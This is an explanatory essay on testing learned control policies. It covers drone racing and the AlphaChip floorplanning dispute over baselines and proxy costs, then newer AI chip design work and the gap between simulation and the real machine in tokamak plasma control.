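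Race results depend on the conditions as much as on the policy. Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the team that lost to Kim, told Dajani that unfamiliar lighting can affect a drone's camera and that disturbances from a nearby drone can make it lose control. A perfect record in one hall doesn't bound the failure rate in a hall with different lighting. A record against ordinary racers also doesn't show how the policy would perform against an opponent trained specifically to defeat it.

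A simulator can easily run thousands of races. Bahnam and colleagues compared simulated races with their real flights. The simulated times were close to the real ones, but the crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the errors in the drone's vision that sometimes caused real crashes. Many simulated races can therefore give a precise estimate of the failure rate in simulation, but the real drone may fail at a different rate.

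### Speed or completion

Simulation is more useful for comparing policies with each other under identical conditions. Geles and colleagues ran 64,000 simulated races with four drones each. Some policies had trained alone on an empty track, some in a fixed group of four, and some against earlier versions of themselves. The policy that raced Schaepper had trained through *league play*, in which its opponents were usually earlier versions of itself but a quarter of the time came from a set of 20 other policies, including reckless ones that had trained alone.

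| Training | Average lap | Completion in four-drone races |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 4.93 s | Lowest: failed to finish most races |
| League play | 4.96 s | Highest |
| Fixed group of four | 5.02 s | Better than training alone, but poor against unfamiliar opponents |
| Earlier versions of itself | 5.06 s | About 80% |

The policies that trained alone had the fastest laps but the lowest completion rate. The problem would go unnoticed on an empty track, but when four copies of such a policy flew together, the chance of a collision at the first gate was 85%, because each copy took the same fastest line without accounting for the others. Lap times don't reflect these crashes, since a drone that crashes at the first gate never completes a lap. Across races with one to eight drones, the policies that trained alone crashed 78% of the time on average, compared with 23% for those from league play,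 which were only 0.03 seconds a lap slower.

When two reasonable measures rank the same policies differently, as they do here, at least one of them leaves something out, and the tester has to work out which one suits the job. The policies that trained alone also took first place most often in the simulated races, despite their many crashes. Someone who cares only about winning might still choose them, but they would be a terrible choice for drones that have to share a warehouse.

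The Delft team faced the same decision with its own networks. One of the faster networks crashed on two of its seven flights but still won the time trial, where only the best time counted. After a crash or repair, the team flew a safer network round the track to recalibrate the camera. It used its fastest network in the last two rounds against the human pilots. None of the networks could detect other drones. This did no harm in the two-drone heats, but in a race between four autonomous drones, the Delft drone hit a slower one while lapping it and came third.

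The rules of a contest can also reward caution. In the AI Grand Prix, a competition for autonomous drones, every team received four identical drones and was eliminated if it wrecked all of them. Brejlová reports in *Z tisíců týmů až mezi deset nejlepších* that one team's drone flew at full speed into the frame of the first gate. A Czech team's drone looked for one gate at a time and flew through it so carefully that one of its makers compared it to a robot vacuum cleaner. It came ninth in the semi-final and qualified for the final.

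Completion rates can also be misleading, particularly when one side is human. Schaepper finished all ten of his solo flights but only 53% of his one-on-one races. Geles and colleagues attribute this to pressure, and say that he flew more aggressively when he was behind. In a race between two, a pilot who is already losing gives up very little by risking a crash. The policy's reward penalised every collision and gave only a small bonus for race position, so it learned mainly to make progress without crashing. Schaepper was trying to win, so their completion rates partly reflect different objectives. A fairer test of safety would give both the same incentive to finish, for example by awarding points for every gate passed.

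## Choosing fair baselines and repeating the test in chip floorplanning

In a drone race, the obvious opponent is the best pilot willing to take part, but in chip design the tester has to choose one, such as an engineer, an old algorithm or a commercial program. The tester also decides how carefully to tune any software and how much computing time to give it, and all these choices can determine the result. Since 2021, researchers have disagreed about whether AlphaChip, Google's method for arranging the blocks of a chip, beat strong competitors or only weak versions of them.

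### How AlphaChip arranges a chip

One part of a modern chip can contain hundreds of large blocks, called *macros*, and millions of small logic gates, called *standard cells*. Many macros are memories. MemPool Group, one of the designs in the dispute, has 324 macros and about 2.6 million standard cells. *Macro placement*, a central part of floorplanning, means choosing where the macros go. If two components that exchange a lot of data are far apart, they need long wires between them, which slow the signals and use more power.

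Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe how AlphaChip works. Their group at the University of California, San Diego, had to work out some of the steps from the behaviour of Google's released software:

1. The software divides the chip area into a grid and gathers the standard cells into several hundred clusters.
2. The policy places the macros one at a time, each at the centre of a grid cell.
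3. A simpler algorithm positions the clusters, pulling connected parts together and pushing overlapping ones apart.
4. The software calculates a cost for the whole arrangement. The policy's reward is the negative of this cost.

The cost has three parts:

R = wire length + γ × density + λ × congestion.

The software estimates wire length by drawing the smallest rectangle around each set of connected points and taking half its perimeter. Density is the average for the fullest 10% of grid cells, and congestion is the average of the highest 5% of values for how much of the available routing space wires and macros use. The weights γ and λ are both 0.5 in the San Diego tests, as Google engineers advised, although Google's original paper gives 0.01 for each.

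R is a *proxy cost*, a quickly computed stand-in for the quality of the final chip. The policy needs a score after every attempt, and the full design software is too slow to provide one. In Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023, revised 2025), *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, AlphaChip's layout for a small processor called Ariane has a cost of

0.092 + 0.5 × 0.509 + 0.5 × 0.829 = 0.761.

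Wire length contributes only about an eighth of this total, so a policy can lower its cost a good deal without shortening the wires.

### Checking that a layout works

AlphaChip's neural network produces a layout and plays no part in the finished chip, whereas a drone's policy keeps making decisions during the flight. Engineers can therefore check the layout before anyone manufactures the chip, without knowing why the policy put a memory block in a particular corner.

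Design-rule software checks for shapes that the factory cannot make reliably, such as wires too close together. Timing software calculates whether each signal arrives before the clock's next tick. These checks catch bad layouts. In the 2023 San Diego study, the design-rule check found about 5,000 violations in AlphaChip's layout of MemPool and about 45,000 in a competing one. Engineers would have to repair or discard such layouts whatever they thought of the methods.

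The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than the alternatives, rather than whether they work. Showing that a layout is better requires comparing it with others, which a design-rule check does not do.

### How the dispute developed

In June 2021, Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* in *Nature*. They wrote that their method took under six hours to produce floorplans "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". The main comparison covered five blocks from Google's AI chips, Tensor Processing Units (TPUs). Outsiders could not repeat this comparison because the designs are proprietary.

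The baselines were human designers, an academic program called RePlAce, and *simulated annealing*, a search method from the 1980s. Annealing makes random changes to a layout, such as swapping two macros. It keeps every change that lowers the cost, and it sometimes keeps one that raises the cost, so that it does not get stuck with the first decent layout it finds. The probability of keeping a change that raises the cost by Δ is

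exp(−Δ / T),

where T, the "temperature", falls as the search goes on. If T starts at 0.005, the search keeps a change that raises the cost by 0.005 about 37% of the time. By the time T has fallen to 0.001, it keeps such a change less than 1% of the time. How well annealing performs depends on the kinds of change it can make, how fast T falls and how long it runs, so a tester can easily make it look worse than it is.

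Another group at Google argued that this had happened. Their internal manuscript, *Stronger Baselines for Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning in Chip Placement*, reported that properly implemented annealing beat AlphaChip. A Google committee declined to publish it in February 2022. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024) write in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the committee found the experiments did not support the conclusions. They add that AlphaChip's developers gave the committee short scripts that produced much better results for AlphaChip than the manuscript had reported.

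Satrajit Chatterjee, who co-wrote the manuscript, sued Google after it dismissed him, alleging retaliation for raising concerns about the research. Goldie and colleagues quote a court declaration in which a Google investigator says the whistleblower suspected fraud but admitted having no evidence of it. The declaration is one side's account, and a ruling on how Google treated an employee would not establish which method produces better layouts.

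In the San Diego group's first comparison, published in 2023, annealing reached a lower proxy cost than AlphaChip in four of six tests on modern designs and in all 17 tests on an older public benchmark. On the larger modern designs, human experts also did better than AlphaChip on most measures of the final chip.

Igor Markov, a chip-design researcher, then compared the *Nature* paper with the two critical studies in *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024. His best argument is that two groups, using different test cases and software versions, both found that annealing did better. But the article contains no new experiments, and Goldie and colleagues point out that it doesn't disclose that Markov co-wrote the internal manuscript. They add that he held a senior job at Synopsys, which sells competing software.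 The ACM later attached an expression of concern to the article, a notice that questions remain unresolved, which does not by itself establish an error.

*Nature* had meanwhile investigated the original paper, and in September 2023 it added a note telling readers about the inquiry. Andrew Kahng, the San Diego study's senior author, retracted the favourable commentary he had written to accompany the paper in 2021. A year after adding the note, *Nature* removed it and published an addendum from the Google team. Goldie and colleagues quote an editor who told them there was "little that actually needs correcting". This is good evidence against the accusation of misconduct, but the editors were deciding whether the paper needed correcting, and an honest paper can still use weak baselines.

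### Google's objections and the repeated test

Google's main objection to the 2023 study was that the San Diego group had not tested the method that *Nature* described. AlphaChip is supposed to learn from experience by *pre-training*, in which the policy practises on other blocks before it sees the one it has to arrange. The San Diego group had trained it from scratch on each design. Goldie and colleagues compare this with testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected to the smaller computing budget, to training that stopped too early and to test cases from old manufacturing processes. (A process of "45 nm" is several generations older than one of "7 nm".)

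The objections were specific enough to test, and the San Diego group reran its experiments to answer them.

| Condition | Google's setup | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 blocks, for 48 hours | None | Google's released network, pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks |
| Programs collecting experience in parallel | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Graphics processors for training | 16 | 8 | 8 |
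| Training iterations | 200 suggested in the released code | 200 | 400, with repeats after failures |
| Manufacturing process | 7 nm or newer | 45 and 12 nm | 45, 12 and 7 nm |

Some differences in computing setup remained. The updated paper quotes Google engineers as recommending the eight-processor setup because it trains on larger batches of experience, and it says that using fewer collectors makes training slower but not worse. The group also ran AlphaChip on the one 7 nm test case that Google has released, a version of Ariane. The run reached a proxy cost of 0.761, which is better than the 0.787 from Google's published run and would be unlikely if the group had set AlphaChip up badly.

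Google was right that pre-training matters. On BlackParrot, a larger processor design, AlphaChip's 45 nm layout had 47.8 m of wire when AlphaChip trained from scratch and 33.2 m when it started from Google's pre-trained network, a reduction of 31%. On a design with 532 macros, training converged only when it started from the pre-trained network. The 2023 study therefore underestimated what the full method could do on difficult designs.

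Pre-training did not always help. On Ariane at 45 nm, the pre-trained network's layout used about 7% more wire than that of the network trained from scratch. The San Diego group also found that the two networks took a similar time to reach a good layout of Ariane, whereas Google had reported six hours with pre-training and 48 without.

In 2023, the San Diego group reported that AlphaChip used up to 10% less wire when it started from a rough layout made by commercial software, a step the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Goldie and colleagues replied that they used this layout only to balance the clusters of standard cells and could leave it out without loss. In the repeated test, on Ariane at 7 nm, the rough layout gave no advantage. The two tests differed in process, software version and length of training, so the earlier result may still be right for the earlier version, but it is now weak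 evidence against the method.

### Wire lengths on three processors

The updated San Diego paper compares the pre-trained AlphaChip with four baselines: an improved form of annealing, a newer version of RePlAce, a commercial tool from the software company Cadence, and human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego. After each method placed the macros, the same commercial software finished the design. The table gives total wire length in metres.

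| Design and process | AlphaChip | Annealing | RePlAce | Cadence | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane, 45 nm | 5.00 | 3.98 | 5.13 | 4.06 | 4.68 |
| BlackParrot, 45 nm | 33.17 | 28.94 | 26.85 | 23.14 | 25.92 |
| MemPool, 45 nm | 112.49 | 115.23 | 113.32 | 102.91 | 107.60 |
| Ariane, 7 nm | 1.01 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 1.18 |
| BlackParrot, 7 nm | 8.88 | 7.27 | 6.72 | 6.10 | 6.52 |
| MemPool, 7 nm | 27.21 | 26.90 | 26.24 | 23.26 | 24.57 |

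On MemPool at 7 nm, only one of the two versions of AlphaChip converged, and the table gives its result.

Cadence's tool used between 9% and 31% less wire than AlphaChip. The human experts used less wire than AlphaChip in five of the six rows, and AlphaChip beat them by 14% in the other, Ariane at 7 nm. Annealing also beat AlphaChip in five rows, though on MemPool the two were within 3% of each other. These results are hard to reconcile with a general claim that AlphaChip is superhuman.

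The improved annealing shows how much a baseline can gain from tuning. It runs 80 searches at once, pauses them at intervals, and replaces the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight, a technique known since 1994. Cheng and colleagues report that it lowered the proxy cost by up to 26% compared with their own earlier annealing, while using a quarter of the processors. If even the critics' baseline had that much room for improvement, a single comparison with "simulated annealing" is weak evidence unless the tester also reports how much effort went into tuning it.

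A baseline's date matters too. Google's supporters can reasonably say that a method published in 2021 should only have to beat the software of its time, and that Cadence's program is closed, so outsiders cannot tell whether its makers borrowed from AlphaChip. The San Diego group therefore ran Cadence's 2019 and 2020 versions on Ariane at 7 nm. Both produced layouts with about 0.88 m of wire, still 13% less than AlphaChip's. For an engineer choosing a tool today, though, the fair comparison is with the best program available now.

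The ranking can change when layouts are compared on timing instead of wire length. *Total negative slack* adds up how late signals arrive. On Ariane at 45 nm, Cadence's layout had short wires, but its signals were late by a total of 197 nanoseconds, compared with 52 for AlphaChip and 47 for the human experts. Someone who cared mainly about clock speed would have preferred AlphaChip's layout to Cadence's. On BlackParrot at 45 nm, the total was 1,487 nanoseconds for AlphaChip and 3,013 for annealing, but only 322 for the human experts.

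Chance affects timing more than it affects wire length. The San Diego group trained AlphaChip from scratch nine times on Ariane at 7 nm and ran annealing from ten different random starts. AlphaChip's wire length ranged from 0.99 to 1.03 m and annealing's from 0.89 to 0.90 m, so chance is unlikely to explain that gap. But AlphaChip's total lateness ranged from 60 to 355 nanoseconds. The main comparison provides only one timing result for each method, which is a weak basis for ranking them.

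AlphaChip also used far more computing. Counting one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, as Google had done, the San Diego group estimated that BlackParrot at 45 nm took 21,507 processor-hours with AlphaChip, 896 with annealing and fewer than three with Cadence's tool. Giving every method the same budget would therefore not help AlphaChip in this comparison. At the cloud prices quoted in the paper, AlphaChip's run cost about $2,100 and the annealing about $36. The difference matters mainly because AlphaChip's layout was usually no better. A company designing an expensive chip would gladly pay that much more for a better layout.

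The results cover three open processor designs, none of them a TPU. The 7 nm process in the table is a public academic model rather than a factory's own process. On Google's real 7 nm version of Ariane, an estimate made before final wiring showed annealing needing 14% less wire than AlphaChip, but the released files lack the information needed to test timing. AlphaChip could still be better on the blocks Google designed it for, particularly after training on similar ones.

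### When a lower proxy cost is not a better chip

The proxy cost that AlphaChip trains on can be misleading. For BlackParrot at 45 nm, the human experts' layout had a proxy cost of 1.263, 30% worse than AlphaChip's 0.970. But in the final design, the experts' layout used 22% less wire and 2% less power, and its total lateness was less than a quarter of AlphaChip's.

The San Diego group tested the connection more broadly by taking 30 AlphaChip layouts of Ariane at 7 nm, all with a proxy cost below 1.0, and completing each design. They then compared the two rankings with *Kendall's rank correlation*:

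τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs.

A τ of 1 means the rankings agree completely, and 0 means they have no overall relation. For proxy cost and final wire length, τ was 0.40, so the layout with the lower proxy cost also had the shorter wires in about 70% of pairs. For proxy cost and total lateness, τ was 0.09, so the layout with the lower proxy cost also had less total lateness in about 55% of pairs, close to the 50% expected by chance.

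Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this test that weak correlations are normal in machine learning. They gave the example of language models, which become useful even though they train on a noisy signal, guessing the next word. They also objected that the San Diego group had included only layouts with a low proxy cost. Leaving out bad layouts does tend to reduce a correlation, and the proxy may be good at rejecting terrible ones. But a comparison with human experts involves good layouts, where this proxy is least informative.

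*Benchmarking End-To-End Performance of AI-Based Chip Placement Algorithms* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) reports that quick intermediate measures often fail to match the power, speed and area of the final design, a problem that extends beyond AlphaChip. Annealing and AlphaChip minimise the same proxy cost, and on BlackParrot and MemPool both used more wire than Cadence's tool and the human experts, who were not optimising for that proxy. The proxy may therefore limit AlphaChip's results more than reinforcement learning does. The 2023 San Diego paper says that a proxy closer to the final measures would probably improve those results.

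### Google's evidence from its own chips

The best evidence for AlphaChip comes from a test that Google has described but not released. In May 2020, Google compared its method with human experts and two leading commercial programs on 20 TPU blocks. The engineer responsible for each block ranked the layouts by their final measurements without knowing which method had produced them, and seven other experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip came first most often. It beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with three ties, and the other 15 to 1, with four ties. If AlphaChip and the first program were equally good, AlphaChip would win at least 13 of the 17 untied comparisons only about one time in 40.

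This test was better designed than many published comparisons because it used final measures, strong baselines and judges who did not know where each layout came from. But nobody outside Google can examine the layouts or repeat the test, and Goldie and colleagues say that the commercial licences forbid a public comparison. An outside tester would also want to know how carefully Google's engineers had set up the commercial programs, and whether AlphaChip had been trained on any of the 20 blocks. If the results are accurate, the most natural explanation for why they differ from San Diego's is that AlphaChip does well on TPU blocks and less well on unfamiliar designs.

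Google also points to its own use of the method. It sent 10 AlphaChip layouts for manufacture in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next TPU generation. It also adopted seven in its Axion processors. Goldie and colleagues say AlphaChip handled a larger share of the blocks in each TPU generation and beat the human experts by a wider margin. The chipmaker MediaTek has said it extended the method for its own advanced chips.

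Markov suggested that Google might have used inferior layouts to support its research paper. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd because the TPU is a multi-billion-dollar project. They also say they worked for a long time to earn the TPU team's trust, even after AlphaChip was beating human experts on the measurements. Their argument is persuasive up to a point, since engineers with a chip to deliver would be unlikely to keep accepting layouts that made it noticeably worse.

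But adoption is not a controlled comparison, because the number of layouts used doesn't show how many AlphaChip proposals the engineers rejected or how good the best alternative was for each block. If engineers try several methods on each block and keep the best result, a method can be used in every chip generation even if its layouts are rejected for most blocks. Engineers might also accept a layout that is only as good as their own because it saves them weeks of work, which would be a sound reason to use AlphaChip but not evidence of superhuman quality.

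Engineers also have reasons to hesitate. The San Diego group found that AlphaChip could converge in one run and fail in the next with the same machine, design and random seed, while annealing gave identical results every time. A design team that must rerun its tools after a late change will value that consistency, and some engineers also prefer a layout whose organisation they can understand.

### A comparison both sides could accept

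The arguments on both sides point to a test that could settle much of the disagreement:

1. Both sides agree on the designs before seeing any results. They publish every input file, so that others can repeat the work. Goldie and colleagues complain that they asked the San Diego group more than ten times for files behind its 2023 results, while the group complains that Google's TPU data is unavailable. The updated study releases its code and data, although its 12 nm process remains proprietary.
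2. Supporters of each method tune it themselves on separate practice designs. This prevents a critic from running AlphaChip badly and a developer from running annealing badly.
3. Every method gets the same budget of computing and engineers' time. The testers report pre-training separately, since a company can spread its cost over many chips.
4. Each method runs several times on each design, and the same software completes every layout. The testers decide beforehand how to trade wire length against timing and power, so that nobody can pick the measure that flatters a favourite.
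5. A group with no stake in the result repeats the test. Kahng helped to create RePlAce, Markov worked for a competitor, and Google's authors are defending their own method, so an outsider's result would carry particular weight.

The last step is only partly complete. Cheng and colleagues say outside researchers, including a reviewer of their paper, reproduced their annealing results. A separate team at Google reproduced the *Nature* results before Google released the code. As of November 2025, the San Diego group knew of no published reproduction of the *Nature* results from outside Google.

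### AI chip design in 2026

By late 2026, much of the attention had moved from specialised policies such as AlphaChip to general AI models that write and revise chip designs. In November, *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (OpenAI, 2026) described how the company's models had improved circuits in Jalapeño, its first custom AI chip. *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网, reports OpenAI's estimates that the changes cut standard-cell area by about 13% in one type of computing unit and 10% in another. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. The models also improved measures of power, performance and area by up to 14% on important blocks of a leading AMD graphics processor.

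Unlike AlphaChip, which does floorplanning by moving blocks without changing what they compute, OpenAI's models rewrote the code that describes the circuit, so a mistake could make the chip give wrong answers. Testers therefore have to show that the new circuit still works correctly before they check whether it is smaller. OpenAI says tests on the manufactured Jalapeño chips confirmed its improvements. AMD included some of the changes in designs it recently sent for manufacture, and checked others on blocks of its next flagship processor.

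The baseline for the area figures is sensible because the new circuit replaces one that does the same work. The AMD figure is less informative because "up to 14%" is only the best result, with no average given. OpenAI also says the models achieved in under five months what would normally take about a year. That compares a real project with an estimate of how long engineers would have taken without the models. A firmer test would give a second team the same block and the same five months. Such comparisons may soon be harder to arrange, since Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, reports plans for a model that operates the design software itself, which would make the baseline program and the AI system parts of the same product.

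Public benchmarks can report a model's failure rate as well as its best result. In *AIChipBench* (2026), an AI agent designs or improves part of an AI accelerator, testing it along the way. The benchmark then freezes the design and sends it to a separate evaluator, so the agent cannot adjust its work to suit the final checks. A design counts as an improvement only if it remains correct, runs at least 5% faster and uses at most 2% more of the chip's basic logic units. The overall score multiplies the success rates for producing correct designs and for improving existing ones, so a model that succeeded half the time at each would score 25 out of 100. Both rates count every attempt, including those in which the agent never submitted a design. The two best models, Sol 5.6 and Fable 5.1, scored about 25, while Astra 6 and Opus 5.5 scored below 17.

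## Moving from simulator to machine in plasma control

A policy that controls a fusion plasma may issue 10,000 sets of commands a second, so engineers can't check its output before it is used, as they can with a chip layout. They have to decide beforehand whether to trust the policy, and most of their evidence comes from a simulator. The *simulation gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in the simulator and on the real machine. Fusion researchers have documented this gap unusually well, because several teams have published results for the same policy in both settings.

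### How a tokamak holds its plasma

A *tokamak* is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from their nuclei. According to Physics World's *AI keeps fusion plasma in check*, the nuclei need temperatures of hundreds of millions of degrees to fuse, and a plasma that touches the wall loses heat and damages the machine. A large electric current flows through the plasma around the ring, and coils outside the chamber push and pull on this current to set the plasma's position and shape. One run of the machine, called a *discharge*, lasts a second or two on the Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne, Switzerland.

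Physicists often stretch the plasma vertically, because an elongated plasma keeps its heat better. They do this with coils above and below it that attract the plasma's current. If the plasma drifts upwards, the upper coils pull harder and the lower ones pull less, so it drifts faster. Without correction, a small displacement z₀ grows as

z(t) = z₀ · e^(γt),

where γ is the growth rate. In one very elongated TCV plasma, γ was above 1,400 per second. At that rate, an error of 1 mm becomes 1 cm in about 1.6 milliseconds, which leaves time for only 16 commands. If the controller fails, the plasma can hit the wall and collapse, an event called a *disruption*. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, report that 95 of 251 discharges on their Chinese machine disrupted, and that uncontrolled vertical movement caused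 77% of these disruptions.

To control a plasma in the conventional way, engineers first calculate the coil currents that should produce the planned shape. They then add separate feedback loops for the plasma's total current, its height and its distance from the centre of the ring, and often another for its shape. Many of these loops use a rule called PID control:

correction = K_p · e + K_i · ∫e dt + K_d · de/dt.

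Here e is the difference between the target and the measurement. The first term responds to the present error. The second, the integral, keeps growing while any error remains, so it removes small offsets that would otherwise persist. The third responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop and try to keep the loops from disturbing one another. They have to repeat much of this work whenever physicists want a new plasma shape.

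### What the 2022 controller improved

Degrave and colleagues replaced these loops with a single neural network that reads 92 magnetic and electrical measurements and sets the voltages of TCV's 19 control coils. The network learned without demonstrations, and it trained entirely in a simulator because training on the tokamak would have been impractical.

To produce a new shape, the team changed the targets and the reward and trained again, usually for one to three days. The team also held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds. Degrave and colleagues think existing methods could probably do this too, but only after a lot of work. They did not run a conventional controller on the same tasks, so the evidence supports claims of a wider range of shapes and less design effort, but not of better accuracy.

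### Preparing the policy for the real machine

The simulator treats the coils and the metal of the chamber as electrical circuits that affect one another. It then finds the plasma shape for which the magnetic force balances the pressure:

J × B = ∇p,

where J is the density of the electric current, B is the magnetic field and ∇p is how steeply the pressure changes from place to place. The simulator does not calculate how heat moves through the plasma. It describes the pressure and the distribution of the current with a few adjustable numbers instead. Even this simplified simulator is slow. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, estimate that simulating one second of plasma during training takes about five hours, which is why the 2022 team ran 5,000 copies in parallel.

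The team measured the delays and noise in TCV's sensors and added them to the simulator. It also gave the simulated power supplies a delay and a voltage offset, part of which changed at random from run to run. Delays are especially important in an unstable system because if a correction arrives d seconds late, the error has already grown by a factor of e^(γd).

Some properties of the plasma vary between discharges, and the controller cannot measure them directly. The team therefore used *domain randomisation*, which means varying the simulator's physical parameters during training. Each simulated run had a different electrical resistance, pressure and concentration of current at the plasma's centre, drawn from ranges seen in real experiments. The policy never received these values, so it had to learn commands that worked for every combination. A policy gets no practice outside the ranges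 used in training, but making them very wide may reduce its precision.

The team also trained the policy to avoid conditions that it knew the simulator represented badly, a method it called *learned-region avoidance*. Entering such a region reduced the reward or ended the simulated run with a large penalty, and the team enforced operating limits, such as the maximum coil current, in the same way. For example, a power supply could get stuck at zero when a coil's current changed direction and the controller asked for too little voltage. After the team penalised currents near zero, the policy learned to apply more voltage during the change. The method only works for problems that are already known.

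The network also had to run within half of TCV's 100-microsecond control cycle, because other tasks take up the other half. The team kept the network small, compiled it into efficient code and ran an automated timing test on every compiled version before using it. The team also had to check numerical accuracy, because the control computer uses a different type of processor from the training hardware.

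A conventional controller still formed the plasma at the start of each discharge. At a preset time, called the *handover*, the policy took control of the coils. The simulated runs had started from the same point, using plasma states reconstructed from an earlier experiment. The team did not adjust the network's weights after training, so the discharges directly tested what it had learned in simulation.

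### How closely the plasma followed its targets

In the first demonstration, the policy raised the plasma's current, stretched it, moved it 10 cm and returned it to a state suitable for shutdown. The team considered it reasonable for the current to be off by up to 5 kA and the shape by up to 2 cm. The table gives root-mean-square errors for this and four harder tasks.

| Plasma | Error in current | Error in shape |
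|---|---|---|
| First demonstration | 0.62 kA | 0.75 cm |
| Strongly elongated | 1.2 kA | 1.6 cm |
| Shape proposed for the ITER reactor, with extra heating | 2.6 kA | 1.4 cm |
| "Negative triangularity", a reversed D shape | 3.5 kA | 1.3 cm |
| "Snowflake", which spreads the exhaust over more of the wall | 0.50 kA | 0.65 cm |

All the errors are within the team's targets. The shape errors are less precise than they look, because the team estimated the plasma's edge from magnetic measurements after each discharge, and such estimates typically agree with camera images only to within about 1 cm. The table also covers only a handful of successful discharges and gives no failure rate. In slides from a 2023 workshop, Degrave and colleagues say deployment "mostly just worked", but that they first had to revise the reward and upgrade the simulator.

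Before the heated discharge, the team ran the same policy with the same targets but without heating. The two discharges went similarly until the heating began. The unheated run was an easy way to test repeatability, and it meant the team added heating only after the policy had worked without it.

Some quantities, including the elongation, settled slightly off their targets. A PID loop would normally remove such an offset with its integral term, but this network had no memory of past errors. A network with memory might do better, although Degrave and colleagues warn that it could become too specialised to the simulator.

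In another experiment, the team specified only the plasma's position and current. The policy made the plasma rounder, which eliminated the vertical instability. This was a sensible solution to the task as stated, but it would have disappointed a physicist who wanted an elongated plasma because it retains heat better. The physicist would not have found the problem by checking the errors in position and current.

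### A better score in simulation and a worse one on the machine

Tracey and colleagues tried to make the controllers more accurate. For the simple task of holding a plasma in a fixed shape, they tightened the reward so that only a perfect match earned the maximum reward. They then tested three policies in the simulator and on TCV.

| Policy | Shape error in simulation | Shape error on TCV |
|---|---|---|
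| Earlier policy | 0.688 cm | 1.209 cm |
| Updated training | 0.350 cm | 0.698 cm |
| Updated training and stricter reward | 0.178 cm | 0.863 cm |

The updated training helped both in simulation and on the machine. The stricter reward then halved the error in simulation but increased it by 24% on the machine. Someone choosing by simulator score alone would have picked the policy that did worse on the machine. Tracey and colleagues suggest that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training and that the policy trained with the stricter reward performed less well there. That policy's error started low and grew during the discharge, which fits this explanation. But each policy ran for only one discharge on TCV, so ordinary variation between discharges could also explain the difference.

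They also used a stricter reward for the snowflake, whose shape depends on two *X-points*, places where the magnetic field lines cross. The error in the positions of these points fell from 3.66 cm in an earlier discharge to 1.74 cm. But 0.58 seconds after handover, the plasma began to oscillate vertically and disrupted. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the period before control was lost, so it does not measure the failure that matters most to an operator.

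To reduce the persistent offsets, the team gave the network an extra input, the average error in the plasma current since the start of control. This provides some of the benefit of an integral term without requiring a network with memory. In simulation, the offset in the current shrank considerably, while shape errors rose slightly.

Simulation can still show where a policy is likely to stop working before it runs on the machine. When the team moved the target shape down by 2 cm without retraining, the simulated shape error rose only from 0.67 to 0.78 cm. The error reached 3.4 cm with a 10 cm shift, and at 20 cm the policy could no longer form the required shape. A policy that fails such a test is unlikely to work on the machine, though passing does not guarantee success.

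### Conditions and limits missing from training

At DIII-D, a larger tokamak in San Diego, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies to avoid a different problem. In a *tearing instability*, the magnetic surfaces that confine the plasma break, often causing a disruption. High pressure is good for fusion but makes tearing more likely. The team used data from earlier discharges to build a model that predicts the pressure β and the risk of tearing T, and gave the policy the reward

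R = β if T < k, and R = k − T otherwise.

The threshold k sets how much risk the policy may take. The team tried values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, with one discharge for each. The policies trained with 0.5 and 0.7 kept the plasma going until the planned end, but the most cautious policy, at 0.2, failed.

The cause was a limit missing from the policy's training. DIII-D's operators had set a minimum heating power to keep the plasma in its high-performance state. When the risk rose, the cautious policy called for less heating, but the power was already at this minimum. The prediction model had given about 300 milliseconds' warning, but the policy had no useful response left. A more cautious reward made the missing limit more dangerous, because a policy that often reduces the heating reaches the minimum more often.

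Seo and colleagues also report that the estimated risk stayed just below 0.5 in the middle experiment. That estimate comes from the same model used to train the policy, so any mistake in the model could affect both. The plasma's survival is better evidence because it does not depend on the model, but it comes from only one discharge.

Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) used learned policies to control the shape of DIII-D's plasma. In the simulated runs for their first policies, the plasma cooled without extra heating. On the machine, errors in shape and position stayed below 2 cm at low plasma pressure but grew as particle beams heated the plasma. In one discharge, the plasma's outer edge moved much closer to the wall.

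For later policies, the team kept the temperature and density steady within each simulated run but multiplied them by a new random factor for each run. These policies held the shape to within 1.5 cm and the centre to within 1 cm, and changes in heating had no visible effect. The team also changed the reference discharge and the number of sensors, so the new training may not explain the whole improvement. The largest remaining error was about 4 cm, in the height of the X-point. Subbotin and colleagues expected it because that height depends on the current near the plasma's edge, which their training did not control.

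### A comparison with the operating controller

The EXL-50U experiments, published in August 2026, come closer to a comparison with conventional control. Xing and colleagues trained a policy to control only the plasma's height and used it in more than ten discharges. In each one, it kept the plasma stable during its assigned period. By the calculation used for the racing drones, about ten successes are consistent with a failure rate of one in four.

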